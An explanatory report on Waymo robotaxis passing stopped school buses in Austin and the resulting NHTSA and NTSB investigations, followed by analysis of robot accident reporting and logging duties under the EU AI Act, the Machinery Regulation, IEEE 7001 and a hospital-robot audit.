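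The investigation began with a similar case in Atlanta on 22 September, when a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA had a report of only this one incident, but thought earlier ones were highly likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

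Waymo had also found an incident on that date through its own monitoring. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. If this is the Atlanta case, the two accounts differ on whether the car stopped at all.

The news from Atlanta led Austin's school district to review recordings from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The bus cameras photograph vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, so the district can detect violations by driverless cars without data from the company.

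Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, reported 19 violations, including five after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. Five in 15 days is a higher rate than the district's overall average of 1.5 a week. In one case, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads while students travel to and from school.

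Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it would suspend its service, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall but refused to suspend its service. The company said that a software fault could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then keep going. It had updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

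Some of the five later violations may have involved cars still running the old software. The recall report covers versions released before 5 November, but Waymo gave 17 November as the date of the update. The bus cameras could show that a car broke the law, but not which software version it was running.

The violations continued after the recall. Waymo tested two of its cars with seven school buses from different manufacturers for four hours, according to a document published by the Oregon Legislature. The man who provided the buses said "another two or three violations" followed the test. By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations and reported them to the police, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

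One of the cases it is examining had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened on the morning of 12 January:

1. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. The car sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
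3. The assistant answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
4. The car drove past the bus.

On a camera mounted on the bus, this would look like the software fault that Waymo had described, since in both cases a car stops and then continues. To tell them apart, investigators need the company's record of the question and the assistant's answer. They also need the images the assistant saw, to judge whether the assistant was careless or had a poor view. A rule monitor in the car would not have helped if it had relied on the assistant's answer, because it would have treated the rule as not applying. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause.

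Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus, but that does not prove Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people. Testing the claim would require knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus, and the district's letter includes only violations. The city's total may also be higher than the district's figures, because a camera on a school bus records only what happens near that bus.

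In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that this investigation covers 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the fix, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* also reports. NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents from Austin's 23 violations, because at least 14 of those had occurred by Waymo's letter of 5 November.

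Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. A lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because someone must notice and report a violation before it leads to a citation. The period also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road.

### Accidents that nobody has to report

Accidents with other robots are much harder to find out about. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues searched a US government database of workplace accidents since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 cases, 29 of them fatal. Another US agency had counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Surgical robots had a fuller record, with 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures. But the researchers knew only from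 a newspaper that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre.

The US order on crash reports applies to road vehicles, so it would not require a report if a robot injured someone in a kitchen. The number of robots outside such schemes is growing. *When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026), a paper on liability for harm by humanoid robots, puts global installations at about 16,000.

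### What European law will require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor its performance after sale. Other articles require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain, so a manufacturer could record each blocked action without saving the camera image that led to it.

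Whether a robot counts as high-risk is less clear. Annex III of the Act has no general category for robots. Its point 1 covers biometrics, such as identifying people remotely or recognising their emotions, so Qin and colleagues are mistaken when they say that point 1 makes autonomous systems in physical environments high-risk. A household robot could fall under point 1 if it reads its owner's emotions, but not if it only heats soup.

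A robot is more likely to qualify under Article 6(1). That provision covers AI that is itself a product regulated by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if an independent body must assess the product. The original list included the EU's machinery law.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

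Even then, Article 12 may not apply to some robots. *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, discusses whether an exemption for machinery covers surgical robots, and notes continuing uncertainty about how to classify AI in products of mixed types. If a robot is exempt, its manufacturer's duties will come mainly from the machinery rules.

Those rules are in the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027. *Bringing AI legally compliant into practice* describes how the research institute Fraunhofer IPA has already helped 15 companies prepare for it and the AI Act. Annex III of the regulation sets two duties to keep data, both more specific than Article 12 of the AI Act.

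| Source of the duty | What the log has to cover | Minimum time to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help people identify risks and monitor the system | Six months |
| Machinery Regulation, on self-evolving control systems | Decisions by software that performs a safety function | One year after collection |
| Machinery Regulation, on all control systems | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload |

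The record of software versions would show which software was running, which the bus cameras in Austin could not. The duty to record decisions is narrower than it looks. It would probably cover a guard that stops the arm when someone comes within 0.5 m, since that is a safety function, but it might not cover the planner that chose to put a steel bowl in the microwave. The duty also applies to machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", and lawyers could disagree about whether this includes a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

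The regulation requires these records only so that a manufacturer can prove to a national authority that a machine meets the rules. It gives the owner of a kitchen robot no right to see them. An injured person may have more success under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026. Sidley explains that the directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer could be liable for a defective AI component even if it had complied with the AI Act. The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep logs that could show it is not liable, though the same logs could prove a claim against it.

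### A transparency standard and an audit of hospital robots

IEEE 7001, a technical standard, sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 for none to 5 for the most. It has separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts, because a simple explanation that suits a robot's owner would be of little use to an investigator. Investigators need the robot to have recorded enough for them to trace the events that led to an accident. A hospital buying a robot could specify the level it wants for each group. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer has to reach a level only if a contract or a law requires it.

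An auditor can examine a robot's records and procedures before anything goes wrong. Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026), in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, developed an audit framework and tried it on robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. These robots learned to control their movements by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The framework turns duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into criteria an auditor can check at each stage of a robot's life.

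The hospital case raised problems that an auditor of ordinary software would not face. The robots are subject to the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and hospital rules, and several organisations share responsibility for them. No harmonised standards yet define what counts as sufficient evidence under the Act. Lucaj and colleagues found that an audit helps a company comply and improve its robot if it starts early in development. They conclude that existing audit methods are inadequate for robots, because much of the evidence of compliance comes from simulation, and a robot that passes in simulation may still be unsafe in a real hospital.
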